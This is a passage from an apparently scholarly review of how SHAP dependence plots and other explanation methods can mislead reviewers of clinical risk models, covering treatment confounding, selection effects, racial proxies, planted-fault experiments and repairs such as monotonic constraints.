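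For the patient who ate 20 g, conditional Shapley values on the probability scale attribute 44.1 percentage points to carbohydrate and 36.4 to glucose, which together raise the predicted risk from the average of 15% to 95.5%. The cc-Shapley values are 0 and 36.4, so they leave out nearly half of the prediction. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values do not generally add up to the prediction. They consider this necessary because the method cannot treat the variable it is scoring in the same way as the others.

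The cc-Shapley values also describe how the variables relate to the disease, rather than how a particular model uses them. A zero for carbohydrate would hide the model's heavy reliance on it. Someone auditing a model would still need the ordinary plot, and could use cc-Shapley to help explain a strange slope. The older method in *Causal Shapley Values* explains the model, but in the breakfast example it again gives carbohydrate a negative direction.

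As with that method, the diagram is the main obstacle. For their test on real data, Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight proteins whose causal links were already known. Their method also assumes that the diagram includes every common cause, but it could easily omit a doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks.

### Admission as a collider

A collider can affect a model without being one of its variables. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which older people were more likely to have kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease made a hospital stay more likely. They trained boosted trees on 20,000 of the hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease. On another 100,000 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted risks matched the observed rates.

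In the beeswarm plot, older age lowered the predicted risk. Older people go to hospital for many reasons, so a young hospital patient is more likely than an older one to have kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues conclude that an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean that a model works badly. This is right for a model used only in similar hospitals. If a family doctor used the same model to screen the public, it would underestimate the risk for older people, who are the most likely to have the disease.

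*Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a model of intensive-care patients that predicts a lower risk of death for those with AIDS. According to the paper, this prediction is correct, because a patient admitted for AIDS was presumably not admitted for something more immediately dangerous. The prediction does not imply that AIDS itself lowers the risk of death.

### Correct forecasts and dangerous decisions

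Treatment is harder to deal with, because the prediction may change it. Patients with severe sodium excess died less often than those with a moderate excess, probably because they received more treatment. A model that ranks the moderate group as higher risk may predict deaths correctly as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. But if the hospital began to reserve close monitoring for patients with the highest predicted risk, patients with a moderate excess would take priority over those with a severe excess, who would lose the care that probably kept their death rate down.

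Such models estimate what *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk "under current care". A doctor choosing a treatment instead needs to know the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it. Developers usually handle past treatment in one of three ways, none of which reliably provides these two risks.

Some models include the treatment as a variable. PREDICT, a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. The drug probably did not add those four percentage points. People who take it have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no variable for an earlier diagnosis.

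Others train the model only on treated or only on untreated patients. A version of PREDICT trained only on people without medication would still give this woman about 11%, because those people would be healthier. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it.

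Many developers ignore treatment. British family doctors use QRISK3, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, to decide who should start statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those ten years. Some patients may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar people were later treated, and this would not necessarily make any dependence plot look odd.

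A reversed direction has already nearly changed public policy. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers had a lower rate of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers after the model adjusted for other variables. Those variables included lung disease, which smoking causes, so the adjustment probably removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers warned against a causal reading. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers still took smoking to be protective at first, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

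### Should anyone read the direction as a cause?

Carriero and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe the patterns a model has learned but cannot show why patients fall ill, so explanations are a poor way to judge whether a prediction model is believable. On this view, a model should be judged by how accurate and useful its predictions are, and anyone troubled by the slope for age has misread the plot. Sarpong and Commey list similar misreadings from published papers, such as the claim that raising a variable by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value.

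SHAP's documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, among them SHAP's developer, Scott Lundberg. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained boosted trees to predict who would renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effects and could compare the SHAP plots with them.

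| Variable | Direction in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More renewals | None |
| Size of discount | Fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals |
| Spending on advertising | More renewals | None |
| State of the economy | More renewals when it is good | More renewals when it is good |

Customers who needed the product used it more, ran into more bugs and were more likely to report them. Sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave. The model had no variable for how much a customer needed the product, so bug reports and discounts partly stood in for it. Dillon and colleagues see no problem with this if the company only wants to forecast its revenue. It becomes a problem when another team uses the plots to decide how to keep customers, because the plots make it look as if adding bugs would help.

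The advertising result is more worrying because it looks plausible. Advertising went to frequent users and to customers with a recent upgrade, who were likely to renew anyway. A company could have spent a lot of money on advertising before discovering that it had no effect. The plot correctly showed the effect of the economy, which was unrelated to the other variables and to anything missing from the data, but such variables are rare in hospital records.

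Dillon and colleagues also tried double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. It removes from both the variable and the outcome whatever the other variables can predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. The method correctly found no evidence that advertising worked, but it still gave a large negative effect for discounts because it cannot adjust for a need that nobody recorded. Unrecorded severity of illness would bias its estimates in the same way.

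*Causal Shapley Values* takes the opposing view, arguing that explanations should respect causal structure because people tend to think about the world in terms of causes. User studies give some support to this premise about how people think. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign of a variable's contribution as a guide to which way to change it. In *EUCA* (2021), a participant considering a health prediction said that the chart showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors."

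Some clinicians also see SHAP explanations as a guide to treatment. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, three kinds of explanation for one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and four said it could help them choose a treatment. One cardiologist would "factor this into medication dosing". The model was a poor basis for such decisions because its developers had counted a patient's condition as worsening only if doctors had given furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The model had therefore partly learned which patients doctors choose to medicate.

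These studies were small, and Haas and colleagues showed a bar chart for a single patient, not a dependence plot. But professional guidance can encourage the same reading. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) states that interpretability can "transform statistical predictions into clinical insights" and recommends SHAP for this purpose.

Carriero and colleagues are right about what a plot can show, but that doesn't mean the direction can be ignored. A hospital that sends low-risk patients home is making a causal assumption about their risk at home, even if nobody looks at a plot. The asthma pattern was noticed only because the direction of a rule was implausible. An implausible slope is a poor test of a model's accuracy, but it is a good reason to ask what the model will be used for.

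A model's accuracy does not settle the question either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, so it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. In a version of this example with invented numbers, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. A model trained when everyone received radiotherapy predicts 40% survival for the fast-growing group and 70% for the slow-growing group, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival falls from 40% to 20%, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75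 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

Doctors would expect the direction in this model, since fast-growing tumours are more dangerous. The harm comes entirely from the decision. Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal that something had changed, because the model would still predict 40%. But a perfect match would not be a reason to use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the predictions match the outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using a model, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom it makes no difference. Their results assume a simple setting in which the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one.

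Treatment decisions based on such a model can also make its predictions look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO more of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no data to show it.

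### A test for a strange slope

A reviewer who finds an implausible direction can ask how the prediction will be used and whether that use would change the treatment that produced the pattern. The slope may be left alone if treatment would stay the same. If treatment would change, the prediction is the wrong number to base the decision on, however accurate it has been.

| Pattern in the model | Likely source | Reasonable use | Dangerous use |
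|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sodium excess looks safer than moderate | Treatment | Forecasting deaths under current care | Deciding whom to treat or monitor |
| Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Prompt treatment or early admission | Forecasting how many beds a hospital needs | Deciding whom to send home |
| Blood pressure medication raises cardiovascular risk | Earlier illness that led to the prescription | Estimating risk if people continue as they are | Deciding whether to stop the medication |
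| A large breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes | Correction of the glucose reading | Diagnosing diabetes after a meal | Advising patients what to eat |

The breakfast model passes the test as a diagnostic tool because its pattern did not come from treatment. When the pattern came from selection, as with age and kidney disease, the reviewer should instead ask whether the model will be used on patients selected in the same way.

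Whether an implausible direction makes a model wrong depends on how staff use its score, whatever its developers intended. A forecast meant for planning beds can change treatment if it appears beside a patient's name and a low number reassures a busy doctor. If the cause of a pattern is unknown, it is safer to assume that treatment contributed to it.

If a model will be used to change treatment, removing the implausible slope is not enough, because the model would still predict risk under current care. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment each prediction assumes and estimate the risk under every option the doctor is considering. Estimating those risks requires either a randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

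## Does a plausible plot clear the model, and do people notice when it should not?

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and approve a faulty model because its curves look physiologically plausible. The association in the radiotherapy model had a plausible direction, and the harm came from how the hospital used the model. In other cases, the fault is in the data or the model itself, yet every curve still looks normal.

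### Faults that leave the curves intact

A SHAP value explains the model's output, so a plot can't show that the model is predicting the wrong thing. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) describes an American algorithm for finding patients with complex needs that predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and the algorithm halved the number of Black patients referred for extra help.

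An invented example shows why the plots would have looked fine. Suppose the model's only variable is last year's spending. White patients cost $2,000 per chronic illness, and Black patients cost $1,500 because they receive less care. A White patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000 and get the same score. The dependence plot for spending rises steadily, as expected, and the cost predictions may be accurate.

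A faulty outcome label can also produce an association that few people would question. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on these data could learn that being female lowers the risk. The plot would show this association, but a reviewer who already believed that women were at lower risk would see nothing wrong.

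A plot also cannot show a cause that is missing from the data. Suppose a hospital does not record frailty. Half of its 85-year-old patients are frail and have a 30% risk of death, and the other half are fit and have a 10% risk. A model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts 20% for everyone, which is correct on average but wrong for each patient. The age curve rises, as doctors expect, and vertical scatter does not reveal the problem because frailty is not in the model.

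Faults that affect a small group are easy to miss because the group contributes few dots to the plot. Of the 10,763 intensive-care patients that Velichkovska and colleagues started with, 85% were White, 10% were Black and 5% were Hispanic. If a model had learned a separate, wrong curve for Hispanic patients, only one dot in 22 would show it, and a trend line through the plot would hardly move. An additive model would fit one curve for everyone, mostly to the White patients, and nothing in the plot would show that it was wrong for anyone else.

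### A proxy spread over four vital signs

A model built without race as an input can still use it, since other variables may carry the same information. Velichkovska and colleagues tested whether software could predict a patient's recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation during the first day in intensive care. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients from the eICU database, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness.

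Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.74 and classified about two in three patients correctly. The AUC was also 0.74 for distinguishing Hispanic from Black patients, and 0.67 for distinguishing Hispanic from White patients. The model could still distinguish Black from White patients when they were matched on exact age (AUC 0.78). Among patients with heart failure, however, it did no better than guessing.

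No vital sign gives much away by itself. The typical heart rate was 87 in Black patients and 84 in White patients, and typical systolic pressures were 121 and 118 mmHg. But small differences add up. If two groups differ by δ standard deviations on each of d independent measurements, and all the measurements follow bell curves, the best possible AUC is

AUC = Φ(δ × √(d/2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, one measurement gives an AUC of 0.58 and nine give 0.74. The real model had far more than four numbers to work with, because each vital sign entered it in several forms, such as the mean, minimum, maximum and variance. These forms overlap, so each one adds less than an independent measurement would.

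The study's models predicted race, not a medical outcome, so it shows that the data contain information about race but not that risk models use it. Using that information could improve a risk model's predictions if race were linked to the recorded outcome, for example through unequal care. Suppose such a model tilted the curves of nine measurements by 0.1 log-odds per standard deviation, each in the direction that separates the two groups. Each tilt would move the groups' average predictions apart by only 0.03 log-odds, but all nine together would move them apart by 0.27, a 31% difference in the odds.

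A reviewer would almost certainly miss this, because the fault appears only in the sum of the curves and a dependence plot shows one curve at a time. If the slope for heart rate is 0.6 when it should be 0.5, the curve still has its textbook shape, and nobody knows the right slope precisely enough to object.

### When the instrument is biased

Velichkovska and colleagues used SHAP to look for the source of the racial information, and the top variable was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on the finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Earlier research had found that skin colour affects the readings.

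The team then compared the oximeter readings with measurements from an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery. Heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings together predicted race with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC was 0.60 when arterial measurements replaced the oximeter readings. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, although their arterial values were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%).

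The oximeter does not explain all of the signal, since a model that used only invasive measurements still reached 0.64. The team could not identify the source of the rest, but they mention that the choice of which patients get an arterial line may contribute. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Logistic regression reached 0.73 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings but only 0.61 with all the vital signs, perhaps because the full set contained too many variables for 1,688 patients.

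SHAP helped here because the model's task was to predict race, so a high rank for oxygen saturation was suspicious. In a model that predicts death, oxygen saturation should rank near the top, and its curve should fall as saturation rises. Suppose a Black patient's true saturation is 88% but the oximeter shows 91%. If the model lowers the log-odds of death by 0.1 for each extra point, the error makes the patient's predicted odds 26% too low. The plot's horizontal axis shows the oximeter reading rather than the true saturation, so the patient's dot lies on the curve at 91% and does not stand out. In an additive model, colouring the dots by race would not reveal the error, because patients with the same reading get the same SHAP value.

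### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well explanations expose a fault by deliberately introducing a known one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with neural networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

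The team tested four methods, none of them SHAP, that colour the pixels that matter most to a prediction. If an image contained the tag, the colouring mostly fell on it. In the hand X-rays, its similarity to a perfect explanation was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical. But a reviewer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one, where there is no tag to colour. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

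The methods also raised false alarms. When the team ran tagged hand X-rays through a sound model that did not use the tag, the colouring still resembled the explanation expected of a faulty model, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw an explanation, but were not warned about spurious signals, gave it a median of 3, so the explanations made them less willing to recommend the model but did not lead them to reject it. Only one of the groups that had been warned rejected it, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measures the influence of a concept named in advance, such as "tag".

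*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the signal is unknown and concludes, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective. But a person looking at the output of a high-scoring method might still miss the fault.

A newer experiment casts doubt even on the apparent successes. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 images of cats from 4,800 images of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In another version, half of each had one, so it was useless. When the networks trained on the first version were tested on images where the watermark was uninformative, their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which shows that they had relied on it.

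The explanations barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, including Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance regardless of the network's training images. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly responded to how much the watermark stood out. They also warn that someone can deliberately manipulate attributions and so make a harmful model look harmless.

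### What carries over to tables of patient data

Most of the watermark result does not apply directly to a dependence plot, because a column of creatinine values has no bright areas or sharp edges. A marginal SHAP plot also shows a flat line at zero for any variable the model never uses, and the image experiments had no such guarantee for the watermark.

A weaker version of the problem arises when someone looks at a single patient. In a linear model, a patient five standard deviations from the average on a minor variable, with a weight of 0.1 per standard deviation, gets a SHAP value of 0.5 for that variable. This is the same value as for a patient one standard deviation from the average on an important variable with a weight of 0.5. An extreme test result can therefore dominate the explanation even though the model gives that test little weight. A dependence plot avoids this confusion because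 it shows the slope.

The difficulty with unsuspected signals does carry over. The hospital tag resembles the dip in risk where software had filled in missing P/F ratios with the average, since both are narrow and easy to recognise for anyone who knows where to look. The blurred background is more like the information about race in vital signs, because the signal is spread thinly over many inputs and no single one looks wrong.

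### Clinicians shown a biased model

The largest experiment on clinicians tested explanations of X-ray models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran it in 13 American states and published it in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 231 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received only a model's predictions, and another 226 received predictions with explanations. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

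Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations, which were heatmaps of the chest X-ray. The team also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features such as low bone density, but according to the University of Michigan, the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the decline.

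This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model from a heatmap, but only indirect evidence about SHAP plots. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, and the clinician has to work out that fragile bones are a proxy for old age. If the model had used age as a variable, a dependence plot for age would probably have shown a step at 80.

Explanations may add little even when a model is accurate. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

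### Liking an explanation is not the same as catching an error

Most studies of SHAP with clinicians measure whether the clinicians accept its explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a 2026 paper on abnormal heart rhythms, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in the model, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They rated reports on representative heartbeats, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they would have trusted a wrong report less.

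People can trust a model because its explanations match what they already expect. Many of the professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed about heart failure liked SHAP because it agreed with their experience. One said they would have guessed the top-ranked variable, a blood marker of heart strain. But a model with a biased outcome label may also rank the expected variables first, so people could easily trust it for the same reason.

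Explanations do not always increase acceptance. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that adding them to a model's recommendations made no significant difference to health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

A study of whether clinicians notice a model's errors has to include cases where the model is wrong. The Italian project ALFABETO uses models to predict which COVID-19 patients need a hospital bed. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes how ten of the project's clinicians compared SHAP with two other explanation methods. In a thesis on the same three methods, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. If each case counts equally, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every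 correct one. The 86% figure covers all three methods, so it does not show that SHAP led clinicians to follow wrong predictions.

People do better when the fault is easy to recognise. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people without machine-learning expertise explanations of biased loan models, including two kinds of SHAP chart for single applicants. The better people understood a chart, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted the model. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model, so a survey that counted trust as success would have rated the clearest charts worst. The participants were judging whether a loan model used discriminatory factors, which a variable's name can reveal, but the name "oxygen saturation" does not suggest race.

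### Data scientists and dependence plots

Clinicians usually see explanations for one patient at a time. Developers more often look at dependence plots, and in two studies researchers watched data scientists use them.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five explored it with SHAP, including dependence plots, and six used the curves of an additive model. The team had deliberately replaced some high earners' ages with the average, which produced a spike at 38 in the age plot. A program later learned to detect this error from explanations.

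The researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model saw the spike and explained it away, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Clinical researchers have responded to surprising curves in much the same way in several papers.

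Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared the most important. Those who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less willing to deploy it, and few people in either group voiced a specific suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use. People who had the additive model's curves read them more accurately than SHAP users read their charts, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. This supports using an additive model where it predicts equally well, though the study rearranged the names in the rankings and single-person charts, not in the dependence plots.

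Experience does not reliably solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance in such small groups. One novice wrongly recalled from a dependence plot that men had been more likely than women to survive, and took this as support for the model's prediction about a passenger.

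The experts were more sceptical, but they often doubted the wrong thing. When a few anomalous data points made a plot look odd, several blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognised that the plot was showing a fault in the data or the model. In a hospital, blaming SHAP would mean dismissing a correct warning.

These two studies come closest to testing dependence plots, but neither involved clinicians or medical data, and neither compared people who had the plots with people who did not. A direct trial would show reviewers the plots for either a sound model or the same model with a planted fault, without telling them which, and show a comparison group only the usual accuracy figures. It would need to count both the faults reviewers miss and the sound models they reject, because a reviewer who rejects every model will never miss a fault.

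## How can a suspicion raised by a plot be tested and acted on?

Suppose a hospital trains boosted trees to predict death, and the SHAP dependence plot for creatinine peaks at about 4 mg/dL and then falls. Patients with the worst kidney function appear to be at lower risk than moderately ill ones. Treatment is the most obvious explanation, but the fall could also come from chance, the type of model, the choice of patients or a misreading of the plot. A few checks can help tell these explanations apart, and most need only the model and the data used to build it.

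### Narrowing down the cause

The team should write down which direction it expects each variable to push the prediction before anyone opens a plot, because people who see a curve first tend to find a reason for it. Abbas and colleagues took the expected directions for their seven bladder cancer variables from published European risk tables. Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians about prostate cancer and, after further discussion, settled on nine of 23 variables that should only lower survival as they increase. For creatinine, the team might write that risk should not fall as the level rises above 1.2 mg/dL. It should leave the direction open at lower levels, where muscle wasting can raise the risk.

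If the plot then contradicts the note, these checks help to explain why:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the model on resampled patients | The fall comes and goes | Chance, probably because few patients have such high levels |
| Refit with other types of model | Only one type shows the fall | An artefact of that type, not a strong pattern in the data |
| Compare death rates at each creatinine level | Rates keep rising | The fall appears only after the model allows for other variables, such as urea |
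| Draw individual curves | The curves do not fall | The dots misled the reader, and the model does not lower the risk |
| Restore patients whom the team had excluded | The fall disappears | The choice of patients caused it |
| Separate patients by treatment | Risk keeps rising without dialysis | Treatment, not physiology |
| Compare sites and periods | The peak moves when practice changes | Treatment or record-keeping, not physiology |

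The first step, before any refitting, is to count the patients. In the invented example from earlier, the observed risk was 20% at 4 mg/dL and 14.7% at 5 mg/dL. With 50 patients at each level, the standard error of that 5.3-point gap is 7.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. The team would need about 400 patients at each level for the gap to be twice its standard error.

Resampling shows whether a pattern depends on a few patients, and fitting other types of model shows whether it depends on the method. Abbas and colleagues refitted several types of model on 50 different splits of the patients. Logistic regression gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 splits, tumour grade in 47 and tumour stage in 41. A random forest reversed the expected directions about as often as boosted trees did. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the pattern was an artefact of boosted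 trees. For creatinine, a logistic regression with a single weight would be a poor comparison because it cannot represent a peak. A spline model, or a separate weight for each range of creatinine, would do better.

Individual curves are needed because the dots and a patient's prediction can move in opposite directions. Abbas and colleagues used a simple version of this test that needs no chart, worsening one variable at a time. When they worsened the number of tumours, the predicted risk fell in 20% of cases, although only 8% of the SHAP values went against the expected direction. The size of the fall also matters, and for tumour stage the largest was 22 percentage points. In the creatinine case, the team would raise each patient's value from 4 to 5 mg/dL in small steps. If the prediction fell for only some patients, the team would then look for what those patients have in common.

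The choice of patients can distort an association, and this is easy to overlook. Abbas and colleagues had left out 37 people whose cancer had not returned but who had less than two years of follow-up. When they put these people back, a higher stage went with a 41% lower rate of recurrence, compared with 42% without them, which rules out the exclusion as the cause of the association.

Splitting patients by treatment gives the most direct evidence. If dialysis explains the fall in risk, risk should keep climbing among patients who did not receive it. However, the few patients with a creatinine of 5 mg/dL who did not receive dialysis may have been too frail for it or have refused it, and their high death rate would partly reflect that. Changes over time provide separate evidence. Lengerich and colleagues found that the creatinine reversal grew stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the two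 most recent versions of the intensive-care data. Kidney biology did not change in those years, but treatment may have improved. The mix of patients may also have changed, so this finding supports the treatment explanation but does not prove it.

### Testing in another hospital

To test whether the pattern holds at another hospital, the team has to compare predicted with actual deaths there at each creatinine level, or train a new model on that hospital's data. Computing SHAP values for the new patients does not test this, because the model is the same and, if it is additive, its creatinine curve will have exactly the same shape. Suppose the second hospital gives dialysis to only half of its patients with a creatinine of 5 mg/dL. In the invented example, 26.7% of the patients at that level would die, although the model predicts 14.7%.

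Overall accuracy is not sensitive enough to test such a suspicion. Abbas and colleagues tested their models on groups of trial sites left out of training, and the AUC was 0.721 for both the model with the reversed directions and the repaired one. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an AUC of 0.88 in internal testing, 0.84 for patients admitted to one hospital during the pandemic years, and 0.82 in seven other hospitals. These are good results for a model that predicts kidney injury over the next 24 hours, but they provide very little evidence about any one curve.

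Agreement between hospitals does not rule out a spurious association either. Abbas and colleagues found the same reversal for stage in a second British bladder cancer trial, as we would expect if doctors everywhere treat advanced cancer more aggressively.

If the checks suggest that the pattern arose from chance or the type of model, more patients or a smoother model may solve the problem. If they suggest that it arose from treatment, the model has described the data correctly, and any repair requires a judgement about information missing from the data.

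### Removing creatinine or adding dialysis

Dropping creatinine and retraining is the simplest repair, but the new model can learn much of the same pattern from urea, which also rises when the kidneys fail. In the earlier blood pressure example, a model retrained without systolic pressure would give mean pressure a weight of about −0.9, where it previously had none. Dropping creatinine also discards the part of the curve that was right and removes the plot that showed the problem. The team can still look for the fault by comparing average predictions across creatinine levels, since the hospital has those measurements.

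Adding dialysis as a variable seems more logical, since dialysis probably caused the fall, but treatment after the moment of prediction can reveal the outcome. In the kidney-injury model, starting dialysis counts as the most severe stage of the injury, so a variable for dialysis during the next 24 hours would be part of the outcome being predicted. The model's developers left a two-hour gap between the measurements and the period they were predicting, and excluded patients who were already on dialysis on entering intensive care.

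Leaks of this kind can be subtle. Doctors stop a course of treatment early if the cancer returns, so a low number of doses partly reveals a recurrence. Abbas and colleagues therefore left out the number of doses and kept only whether the patient had any such treatment. Restricting the variable to treatment that began before the prediction does not solve the problem either, as the blood pressure medication example showed.

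### Constraining the curve

A monotonic constraint leaves creatinine in the model. As the software builds each tree, it rejects any split on creatinine that would give the group with higher values a lower risk. The kidney-injury model has monotonic constraints on creatinine, urine output, urea and the dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers wanted to make it more plausible, prevent reversals caused by noise or missing data, and help it work on new patients.

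These are sensible aims, but the vasopressor constraint shows how a rule presented as physiology can encode a treatment pattern. Patients on high doses are at greater risk at least partly because they were sicker to begin with. A rule that a higher dose can never lower the predicted risk builds that association into the model permanently.

Constraints also apply only to recorded values. About 28% of the kidney-injury model's training records had no recent creatinine result, and the developers left those values blank so that the model could learn from doctors' decisions to order tests. An untested patient can therefore still get a lower predicted risk than a patient with a normal result.

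For the model that predicts death, the constraint would remove the fall in predicted risk without correcting its cause. With equal numbers of patients at each level, the best non-decreasing fit to the observed risks is 10% at 2 mg/dL and 17.8% at 3, 4 and 5 mg/dL. The predicted risk for the sickest patients rises from 14.7% to 17.8%, still less than half of the 40% they would face without treatment. For patients at 4 mg/dL, it falls from 20% to 17.8%. The model no longer ranks severe kidney failure below moderate kidney failure, but it assigns both the same risk.

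Abbas and colleagues saw the same flattening for cancer stage and defended it, arguing that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect. That is a reasonable choice between the two. But a doctor who reads that the model includes stage may assume that advanced cancer strongly affects its predictions, so the developers should say that it hardly uses stage.

Accuracy is of limited use in judging a constraint. Vallon and colleagues found that constraints improved accuracy when the model was trained on only 100 or 200 patients, and made no difference in larger samples. Constraints that went against the clinicians' expectations reduced accuracy. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to reconsider a constraint, but steady accuracy doesn't show that the constraint is correct. For example, the constraint on bladder cancer stage contradicted the data without reducing accuracy,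 because the model used other variables instead.

The *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation for InterpretML, a free software package for additive models, warns that a model constrained during training may compensate through a correlated variable and so hide the violation. It recommends training without constraints and adjusting the variable's curve afterwards. InterpretML's function for this changes only that curve, so the direction is guaranteed to hold for everyone only if the model has no interaction terms that include the variable. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison of constrained models for credit risk, recommends first looking at individual curves and partial dependence plots from the unconstrained model, then constraining only variables whose direction has clear support.

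### Editing the curve by hand

A doctor can change one curve in an additive model without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for doing this on screen and reports its use on an additive model of the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. A physician and several researchers set the effect of asthma to zero, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk. They accept that these patients' true risk may be higher.

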